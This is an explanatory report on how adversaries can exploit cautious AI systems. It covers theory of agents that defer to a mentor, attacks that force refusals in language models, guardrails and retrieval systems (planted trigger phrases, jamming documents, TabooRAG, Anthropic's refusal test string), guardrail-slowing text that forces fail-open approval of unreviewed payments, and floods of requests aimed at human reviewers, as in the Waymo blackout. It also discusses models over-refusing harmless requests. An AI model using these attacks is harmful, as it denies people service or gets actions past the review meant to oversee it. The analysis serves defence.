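Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that takes actions and earns rewards between 0 and 1. It considers many world models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. A mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, can act in its place. At each step, the agent does the following:

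1. It takes the most probable world models until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would beat the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its plan.

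This is meant to prevent disasters that the designers never thought to specify. If an event has never happened, a world model can fit all the agent's experience and still predict that the event would reduce its reward to zero forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent takes that model into account, so it probably won't cause the event unless the mentor has done so first.

An adversary could exploit this by creating situations in which every possible action is unprecedented. As a simplified example, suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to the true model, in which all surprises are harmless. It gives 1/4 to a model in which the first surprise is disastrous, 1/8 to one in which the second is, and so on. At the first surprise, the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor acts, nothing bad happens, and the agent rules out the first disaster model. After five surprises, the true model has about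 97% of the remaining probability. That exceeds 95%, so the agent ignores the other models and stops deferring. With $\beta$ at 99.9%, the adversary could make it defer ten times.

The adversary eventually runs out of ways to surprise the agent because the agent's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't consider an endless series of disasters equally likely. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy both belong to countable sets that the agent considers, such as the set of everything a computer program could do. They also assume that the actual reward never falls below some positive minimum. Without this minimum, the agent's worst case could keep returning to zero, and it would defer each time.

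The result doesn't assume that situations repeat or that mistakes are reversible, and a world model may depend on everything that has happened so far. The result therefore covers an environment that keeps producing new situations, and even an adversary who watches the agent and reacts, as long as one of the agent's models describes the adversary's behavior.

But the result doesn't limit how many questions the agent asks. The probability of deferring could fall as slowly as $1/\ln t$ at step $t$, for instance. The agent would then ask about 79,000 questions in its first million steps, and the total would still grow without limit. The agent is also impractical to build, because the calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models.

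### A rate for the pessimistic agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler successor with a known rate of learning. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall to some large negative value $-L$. Once it has been getting good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to $-1$ or lower. It also hands over control at random times to learn from the mentor, with a probability that falls over time as $t^{-1/3}$.

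Even without an adversary, random handovers take up a lot of the mentor's time. Each one lasts longer the further ahead the agent looks. If the agent values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, these handovers put the mentor in control for about 19% of the time around step one million, and about 3% around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for most of the first $T$ steps, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor or better. With one mentor, the sum of its squared shortfalls is at most an expression that includes the term

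$$4(L+2)^2\,T^{2/3}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent gave the true environment at the start. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves this probability. An adversary whose tricks take a million bits to describe, or 125 kilobytes, then makes $\ln(1/w)$ about 693,000. With $L = 10$, the limit guarantees nothing for the first $6 \times 10^{25}$ steps, because until then it is larger than any possible shortfall. The agent might learn much sooner in practice, but the theorem offers no useful protection against an inventive human.

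### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent compares each input with earlier ones instead of reasoning about whole worlds. In each round, it either acts or asks a mentor. A wrong action may cause an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent never observes how likely that was. The researchers assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input, with the added risk being at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

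They prove that in general, the agent has to keep asking or will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. In one example of their construction, a million inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. One of two actions is safe throughout each section, but which one is safe varies independently between sections. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. With $L = 1$, each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, because the risk has to rise gradually from zero at the edge of a section. Together, though, they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

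The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple set that the agent knows. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough even if the adversary chooses every input. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that always has to answer. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input and can't concentrate it too much in a small region. That limit stops the adversary from repeatedly hitting the shrinking gap around an unknown threshold. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary can choose exact inputs.

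Their algorithm usually follows a policy that has matched the mentor's past answers well. It asks at random from time to time, and also when the new input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. With $n$ measurements per input, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

apart from factors for the complexity of the policies, the spread of the inputs and a logarithm. For a million rounds, this is 100,000 with one measurement, about 251,000 with two and about 720,000 with ten. The number of questions does grow more slowly than time, but the limit still allows an agent with ten measurements to ask in most rounds.

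In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to agents whose actions affect what happens next. They proved that such an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if it never sees the same situation twice and can't undo its errors. They assumed that the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. An adversary who remembers which tricks worked violates this assumption, unless the description of the situation includes that memory.

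### When an adversary can recreate the doubt

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general condition that limits how many questions an agent is expected to ask a language model. Let $\Phi$ measure what the agent still has to learn, starting at $\Phi_0$ and never falling below zero. If each question lowers $\Phi$ by at least $d$ on average, and $\Phi$ does not rise on average between questions, the expected number of questions is at most $\Phi_0/d$. For the list of $n$ rules, $\Phi$ is the number of wrong rules remaining, which starts at $n-1$, and $d$ is 1.

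If an adversary can add a total of $U$ to the agent's uncertainty, the same calculation gives

$$\text{expected questions} \le \frac{\Phi_0 + U}{d}.$$

This no longer limits an adversary who can add another $d$ after every answer.

The distance rule used by Plaut and colleagues can let an adversary keep an agent asking for help. Suppose only two policies are possible, so a learner that compared them directly would ask at most once. If the range of inputs is unbounded, an adversary can still make an agent using the distance rule ask every time by placing each input a full unit beyond the last. If the inputs are single measurements between 0 and 1, the adversary can't do this for long. In a run of a million rounds, each answer covers everything within 0.0001 of that input, so about 10,000 questions per action cover the range, provided that the agent was about to take the right action.

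Many deployed systems don't learn from the answers, so $d$ is zero. If a remote operator clears a car to pass a box and the car's software stays the same, the same box can stop the car again the next day. Recording the box's location would help until somebody moved the box. A general rule about harmless boxes would be harder to get around, but an adversary could still look for objects it doesn't cover.

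Learning is less useful when the doubt concerns a fact that can change. In Steinberg and Gal's warehouse example, a person can confirm that the robot's motor is fine, but that doesn't show whether the speaker's next announcement will be true. The adversary recreates the doubt by playing the recording again. The agent could learn that most such announcements are false, but it should still ask if a real fire would be bad enough. It can stop asking only if it has other information, such as the motor's temperature, that distinguishes a true alarm from a false one.

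### Whether malicious environments are outside the guarantees

Theorists can reply that they never promised to handle a malicious environment. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, studies games in which an assistant has to work out what a human wants from the human's actions. If the environment can adapt to what the two of them do, then in some games with two possible human actions, any learning algorithm loses at least one-sixth of a point per round on average. The paper therefore assumes an adversary who doesn't react to the human or the assistant.

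Assuming that the adversary doesn't react is a reasonable way to make progress on a hard problem, and it is honest as long as the assumption is clear. But it doesn't help an operator whose adversary does react.

The reply also doesn't apply to all of this research. Li and colleagues and Sayedi and colleagues let an adversary choose every input, and their limits still hold. Cohen and Hutter's result covers any adversary that the agent's models can describe. The impossibility result of Plaut, Zhu and Russell holds even with random inputs and an honest mentor, because the safe action changes too often from one section to the next. A city with enough harmless variety could therefore keep an agent asking for help. If an agent has only a few rules to choose between, even an attacker could soon run out of ways to confuse it.

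All these results assume that the mentor answers every question immediately. An operator can separately test whether the agent learns from answers by planting a box, answering the agent's question about it, altering the box slightly and repeating until the questions stop. If the questions don't become rarer, a proof that assumes the agent learns from each answer doesn't protect the operator.

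## Text that makes a language model refuse or a guardrail block

A few words in the text a language model reads can make it refuse to help someone who asked for nothing dangerous. An attacker can plant those words without contacting that person, because models often read web pages, files and messages from strangers along with the user's request.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the model itself, because its makers trained it to decline dangerous requests. It can also come from a guardrail that checks the request or a proposed action, or from a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off partway. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the program that called the model receives the model's own refusal as ordinary text, while a classifier's refusal ends the answer with a special code. An input that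 fails validation returns an error.

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software puts the page's text into the same input as the request, the earlier conversation and the output of any tools. Training teaches the model to treat some of this text as instructions and the rest as material to work on, but the model receives it all as one sequence. A filter that judges the whole input may therefore block a harmless request because the page contains alarming text.

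Retrieved text can make a model refuse a harmless question even when no attacker is involved. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired medical, chemical and general questions with documents that contained harmful passages. Models refused some harmless questions because of those passages. The effect depended on the amount of harmful text, its arrangement, and the model.

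### Short phrases that block every request

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested how easily an attacker could cause such refusals on purpose. In their main scenario, the victim uses a program that wraps each request in a saved template. The attacker adds a short phrase to the template, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or by offering a doctored template for download. Every request the victim sends then includes the phrase.

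The researchers used a search program to find short phrases that didn't look obviously dangerous but made guardrails block safe requests. They tested the phrases on general questions and on problems in programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Phrases averaging 30 characters, made only of English words, blocked 97.4% of safe requests on Llama Guard 3, a guardrail that anyone can download. The search needed access to the guardrail's internal parameters. The table shows what other attackers could do. In every attack that used a phrase from the search, the phrase came at the end of the request.

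| What the attacker could do | Target | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the template and inspect the guardrail's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% |
| Edit the template and send test queries | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Edit the template and send test queries | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| Edit the template and send test queries | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| Edit the template and reuse a phrase found on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |
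| Fine-tune the model on 10 examples | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| Fine-tune the model on 20 examples and edit the template | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| Fine-tune the model on 20 examples and edit the template | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

The attacker fine-tuned the model, which means training a finished model further on new examples, to make it refuse safe requests. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 examples made GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model, refuse 78% of requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. GPT-3.5 was already an old model at the time.

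These attackers have a lot of access. Someone who can edit files on a victim's computer could break the program, and someone who can retrain the company's model could do much worse than make it refuse. The advantage of forcing refusals is that the victim will probably blame an overcautious filter instead of looking for an intruder. Once the victim does look, they can restore the service by deleting the phrase from the template.

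Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. With the phrase at a random position in the request, the first version blocked 53.5% of safe requests, the second 79.6% and the third 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to deliberately triggered false alarms. They attribute GPT-4o's better results to reasoning, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o, unlike later reasoning models, doesn't work through a problem at length before answering.

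The researchers also tried two existing defences, one that randomly alters the input and one that adds text optimised to counteract the attack. Both made the attack less successful, but the guardrail then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones.

The evidence on Anthropic's 2026 filters mostly concerns accidental refusals. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports complaints that Claude Fable 5 refused harmless requests after its release in June. Anthropic had said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes justified refusals. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). These reports don't show how many refusals an attacker could force.

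Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to attack. An attacker without the model's parameters has to find triggers by trial and error, which only works if refusals are visible. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that it had used invisible ones to release Fable 5 sooner with few false alarms. It apologised and made the safeguards visible, because users should know which ones apply to them and why.

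### Documents that stop a question from being answered

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search component picks the documents closest in meaning to the question, often five, and the model bases its answer on them. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or forum posts, an attacker can add a document to it without hacking anything.

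*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that a single "blocker" document can stop a retrieval-augmented system from answering a particular question, even when the other retrieved documents contain the answer. The paper calls this jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or someone with a criminal record might use it to block answers about their past.

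An attack that causes a refusal is also harder to detect than one that causes a false answer. Users can check a false answer against other sources, but they have nothing to check when a model refuses on the grounds of missing information or possible harm. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable to jamming. This makes sense because the attack exploits a model's tendency to refuse.

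Their attacker had to know the exact question, query the system many times and keep editing the document. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires less, using short planted texts designed to trigger the model's safety training. If the attacker knew how the search component worked, one text could block several similar questions. In the simpler version, with one text for each question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the questions from HotpotQA, a standard collection, and about 25% from two others. These figures exclude questions that the system couldn't answer without an attack, which made up 43% of those in HotpotQA. Users of such a system would be used to getting no answer, so they might not find a few more refusals suspicious.

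Newer models resist these two attacks much better. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats them on GPT-5.2 and compares them with a new attack, TabooRAG. TabooRAG uses a language model to write a false but plausible document that makes the subject of the question seem too risky to discuss. The attacker tests the document on a model they can access, without querying the target.

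| Attack on GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Shafran and colleagues | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Method of Suo and colleagues | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| TabooRAG, with a filter on new documents | 73.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The table gives the share of questions that went unanswered in each of three standard collections. The filter looks for planted instructions, so it usually misses TabooRAG's documents, which don't tell the model to do anything. In another test, a program that checks whether documents are plausible let 96.3% of them through.

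On Natural Questions, the search component retrieved the planted document 82.4% of the time. When it did, GPT-5.2 failed to answer about 93% of the time, even though it usually had four other documents to use.

The documents also work on models the attacker has never tested. Those developed on a small Llama 3 model blocked answers to 77.6% of the questions put to that model and 83.3% of those put to GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that companies train their models to refuse for much the same reasons. Shared standards for refusal have benefits, but they also let one document block answers from several companies' assistants.

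The exact figures warrant caution. The researchers sampled only 200 questions from each collection and counted a reply as a success even if it merely said the answer wasn't available. GPT-5.2 both wrote the documents and judged which replies were refusals, although people checked its judgements. TabooRAG also needs a separate document for each question, so it is best suited to questions that many people ask, such as whether a certain product is safe, because one document could affect everyone who asks.

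### The string that made Claude stop

Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier can cut off an answer mid-sentence without explanation. Developers need to check that their programs can handle this, preferably without writing a request that breaks the rules. Anthropic therefore published a test string, a long sequence of characters that reliably triggered the refusal.

Antivirus software has a similar test, a harmless file that scanners flag on purpose so that people can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post signed by an AI agent called tom, makes this comparison but notes that people run the antivirus test on their own computers, whereas a stranger can plant the refusal string where someone else's assistant will read it. Another difference is that scanners, by convention, flag the test text only if the file contains nothing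 else, so pasting it into a long document shouldn't get the document flagged. The refusal string could stop Claude from anywhere in a long input.

Site owners began using the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a notice about its safety filters. The string didn't always work, partly because Claude often read an older stored copy of a page. In February 2026, monochrome scarab lineart's *of agents and refusals* displayed the string on another personal site and said it had "made the rounds" a couple of days earlier.

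According to *The Refusal String Attack*, somebody used the string against an agent by putting it on tom's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Each time the agent's scheduled task fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Removing Wikipedia from the agent's goals didn't solve the problem, apparently because the string was already in its stored history. The post is an unconfirmed account by an AI agent, but the behaviour it describes matches Anthropic's documentation.

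One copy of the string could keep causing refusals. A language model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message, and the classifier processed the string every time. Refusals continued until someone deleted or rewrote the message that contained it. The Wi-Fi shutdown described earlier ended by itself after a minute, but these refusals could continue indefinitely. In a shared chat, one participant could stop Claude from answering everyone else.

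Anthropic told developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, which is easy once a program detects the refusal. But *Handle streaming refusals*, a later version of its documentation, warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a monitor that only counts errors will miss them.

A program that treats a refusal as a finished job can also create a security hole. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers an automated reviewer that checks source code or design documents. If a submitted document contains the string, the model stops before running any checks, and software that doesn't handle the refusal properly may record the review as complete. Olejnik recommends marking such a review "assessment incomplete" and reviewing the document another way.

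Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. That month's version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation also no longer included the string. Deleting it from the documentation would not have disabled it, so Frichette's report is the main evidence that the string no longer works.

Frichette argues that the string was never a vulnerability in Claude and the risk came from developers who put untrusted text into the model's input without safeguards. Developers could have filtered out one known string. But an assistant that reads the web has to take in untrusted text, and Anthropic chose a trigger that worked inside such text. A reader of Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would move the trigger to a separate part of the request, which web pages can't reach. That change would have kept the test and prevented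 the attack.

Anthropic could disable the string without making Claude less safe, because the string existed only for testing. TabooRAG's documents are a harder problem, because a model that ignored every apparent danger in its documents would also ignore real dangers.

### Guardrails that reason for too long

A guardrail can also stop a system by responding too slowly. AI agents can buy things, change files and run commands, so some developers have a second language model review each action, and the agent has to wait for the result before it acts.

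In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text where agents would read it, to make the models serving as guardrails reason at great length. The guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as they did for harmless text of the same length. The researchers developed the text on one open-source guardrail, but it also worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that they couldn't inspect.

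Delays in complete agent systems varied widely. In a test with several cooperating agents, the average delay was between 1.6 and about 10 times the normal duration, depending on how the text reached the guardrail. The slowest review took 148 times as long as normal, or more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes.

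Without a time limit, this is ordinary resource exhaustion. If the operator sets one, the attack can also force a fallback. When the limit expires without a verdict, the agent either doesn't act (fail-closed), which means the attacker has stopped it, or acts without review (fail-open), which may let the attacker get something harmful past the guardrail.

Zhou and colleagues tested fail-closed and fail-open policies on ten online shopping tasks with a 30-second limit. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, the fail-closed system blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. Under the fail-open policy it completed six, but in one of them it submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. Ten tasks are too few to measure how much an attacker can reduce service, but the test shows that an attack can stop the agent from finishing tasks or let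 it act without review.

A longer limit doesn't avoid the choice, and it lets the attacker cause a longer delay. A normal review in this test took about 1.3 seconds, so one that is still unfinished after 30 seconds is a sign that something is wrong. That is a good reason to block a payment or a deletion. The operator could still let the agent keep searching for products, since an unreviewed search would do less harm.

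Replacing the guardrail with a more capable model may not help. Zhou and colleagues say that such models can reason for even longer because they follow the structure of the planted text more faithfully. But in their shopping test, reviews took 27.6 times as long as normal with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and only 6.9 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the same added delay produces a smaller ratio for a model that normally reasons at length.

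### Triggers as a defence

Aphyr used the refusal string to protect a blog. A company could similarly plant refusal triggers among its files, so that a hacker's AI agent would stop when it read one. The company wouldn't have to detect the intruder first, because the agent's own safety training or filters would stop it.

A trigger works the same way no matter who plants it. Frichette links to a report on malware that used the refusal string, presumably to stop Claude from helping analysts reverse-engineer it. Frichette also points out that a customer could put the string in their own data to halt an automated compliance check.

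A well-known trigger also tends to stop harmless users rather than determined hackers, who can filter it out or switch to a model that ignores it. One of Aphyr's readers feared that publicity would lead someone to release a tool that removes the string, and the agent in *The Refusal String Attack* submitted such a filter to its own software project. Someone who wants an assistant to translate a page is less likely to have such a filter. Triggers may still be worthwhile against careless spammers, who won't bother to adapt, but a site owner should expect to lose some welcome readers too.

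To limit the damage, site owners could sign their triggers digitally, and a model could respond to a signed trigger by skipping that page instead of ending the conversation. A stranger could then no longer stop an agent by editing a Wikipedia talk page.

But a signature only shows who wrote something, not whether other people have a good reason to read it. A malware writer could put a signed trigger in a program so that the model skips it, and a developer could do the same to hide a flaw from a reviewer. To prevent this, the model would have to ignore triggers when analysing malware or reviewing code. A hacker could then claim to be doing one of these tasks, and the company's planted files would no longer stop the hacker's agent.

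## Flooding the people to whom a cautious system defers

A cautious system that asks a human for help can work only as fast as somebody answers. A small staff can usually look after many machines, because each machine asks rarely and at different times. If many machines become unsure at once, they have to queue. Limits on the total number of questions a learning agent asks don't prevent this, since many agents may ask theirs in the same hour.

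### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it can go. The staff answer such requests but don't drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

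According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director told the city's supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. Towards evening, the cars reached more dark junctions and sent more requests for checks, and the staff fell behind.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to company data that officials cited in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), by the county's transport authority, SFCTA, refers instead to more than 1,500 stalled cars. The number of separate cars may be smaller, because one car can stop several times.

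The authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff knew which cars were blocking crews and could phone Waymo to have them moved, but that line was overloaded too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times.

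The flood then reached the road crews, who had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* relays a Washington Post report that tow companies received a flurry of requests. Waymo doesn't tell its rescuers exactly where a stuck car is, and one tow operator said finding it could take ten minutes to an hour. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

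Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair about staffing, but the cars' design also mattered, because many of them waited in the road for answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition from one that simply pauses. He wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

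None of these accounts mentions an attacker. But anyone who could make as many cars unsure at once would get the same result without interfering with the staff.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Because 70 is the number working at once, Waymo must employ more in total, although KQED gives 70 as the total. AutoSpies reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November. With the same number of agents on duty, each would have had 64 cars.

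The ratio alone doesn't show whether the agents are overloaded. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo writes that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. It adds that the cars ask less often per mile than they used to and that staffing will change accordingly, but it declined to give the rate of requests. Markey had asked six other companies the same question, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of them disclosed it either.

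Waymo plans its staffing using request rates by city and time of day. This works well when cars request help independently. If each of 3,000 cars made a one-minute request once an hour, at unrelated times, about 50 agents would be busy on average, and rarely more than 70. But a junction where the traffic lights are out can cause every car that reaches it to request help, so the requests arrive together.

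Waymo's agents return to a general pool after each answer, so a flood of requests from cars in San Francisco could delay an answer to a car in Phoenix. Each request also goes only to an agent with the right certification, so a flood of one kind of question could occupy everyone who can answer it while other agents are idle. Waymo has four assistance centres and moves work between them if one fails, but this does not protect it against too many requests.

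### A queue with assumed numbers

These figures are assumptions, apart from the 70 staff. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through a blackout. Each needs help after five minutes of driving and stands still until an agent answers. Each answer takes an agent one minute.

The staff can answer 70 requests a minute, so answering all 1,000 cars once takes them 14.3 minutes. Each car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 9.3, or about 65% of the time. At any moment, 350 cars are moving, 70 are getting an answer and 580 are waiting for one.

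More generally, let $N$ be the number of cars, $s$ the number of staff, $d$ the driving time between questions and $m$ the time an agent needs for each answer. Then

$$\text{share of time standing still} = \max\left(\frac{m}{d+m},\; 1 - \frac{s\,d}{N\,m}\right).$$

The left-hand term applies when there are enough staff that a car stops only while an agent deals with it, and the right-hand term applies when there are too few.

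| Staff | Driving time between questions | Time per answer | Share of time standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 65% |
| 140 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 30% |
| 70 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 30% |
| 70 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 30% |
| 167 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 17% |
| 300 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 17% |
| 70 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 5% |
| 70 | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 3% |

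Doubling the staff, halving the number of questions per minute of driving and halving the time per answer all have the same effect here. Beyond 167 staff, adding people makes no difference, because the only remaining delay is the minute each answer takes. In practice, some cars would still have to wait, since questions don't arrive at perfectly even intervals.

The last row is closest to Waymo's description of an ordinary day, and at that speed no queue would form. The backlog in December suggests the questions came more often than in this example, took longer to answer, or required a certification that too few agents had. Waymo hasn't published enough data to tell which.

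When there are too few staff, the number of moving cars is $s\,d/m$, which is 350 in the first row. This number doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so extra cars only lengthen the queue. Taking 580 cars off the road would leave 350 moving, 70 getting answers and none waiting. This supports Waymo's decision to park its cars, though parking them sooner would have helped more. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary.

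An adversary needs to send fewer requests when the staff are already busy. If ordinary questions arrive at 56 a minute and take up 80% of the staff's time, the staff can handle only 14 more a minute. An adversary who adds 28 a minute for half an hour creates a backlog of 420 requests and a wait of six minutes. Once the flood stops, the staff clear 14 waiting requests a minute, so the backlog takes another half hour to disappear and the delays last an hour in total.

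### What Waymo has changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it updated the fleet's software to give the cars more information about outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. According to the authority, the company now trains its hotline staff more and has a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo says it can bring in extra staff during major incidents, but it would not tell the supervisors how many.

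Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line that connects emergency staff to a human within 30 seconds. That should help dispatchers, but it doesn't clear the queue of cars waiting for human help.

Reducing the cars' requests for help is probably a better remedy than adding staff, because a car that doesn't need to ask can't overload anyone. But then nobody checks the car's decision. The update also covers a cause of doubt that Waymo already knows about. The Miami Herald reports that three Waymo cars in Atlanta later blocked every lane in one direction at a broken traffic light that was flashing red. Waymo hadn't given a reason, so it is unclear whether those cars were waiting for an answer. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand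 proof that the cars will also cope with an earthquake.

### Floods from attackers and floods from people who don't care

Security analysts faced deliberate floods of false alarms long before robotaxis existed. In 2001, a program called Stick used the public rules of Snort, a popular intrusion detector, to produce harmless network traffic that matched Snort's attack patterns. Stick could set off so many false alarms that analysts would miss a real one. Snort's developers responded with an option to ignore such traffic unless it belonged to an established connection, which is harder to fake.

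Social networks have a similar weakness, because their moderators rely on users to report bad posts. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that filed false reports against activists and critics of the government to get them thrown off Facebook. If a platform hides a reported post until somebody reviews it, false reports silence the author at once, and a longer queue keeps the post hidden longer. If the post stays up until the review, a flood of false reports delays the removal of posts that do break the rules.

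Other floods come from people who have nothing against the reviewers. In 2019, the project behind curl, a free data-transfer program used by billions of devices, began paying rewards to people who found security flaws. Language models then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he reported that the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

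If three people each spend an hour on every report, the team works 20 hours for each genuine flaw it finds when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are. A small chance of a reward and no reason to care about the team's time were enough to make people send these reports, even if they didn't want to burden the team.

Stenberg's decision to end the rewards was a sensible answer to indifferent reporters, who send bad reports in the hope of payment and now have less reason to continue. It would do little against malicious reporters who want to keep the team busy, perhaps while exploiting a real flaw, because they never cared about the reward. It also deprives honest researchers of rewards they would have earned.

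OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists deliberate flooding of human reviewers as "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025). The attacker gives reviewers too many decisions and too little time, so that they approve something they would otherwise have stopped.

### A longer queue or a faster yes

Reviewers who take the same care over every request fall behind. If they spend less time on each one to keep up, they make more mistakes. In the blackout example, the staff would have to answer each request in about 23 seconds instead of a minute to eliminate the wait. Careful review helps an adversary who wants the cars stopped, while hurried review helps one who wants something harmful approved.

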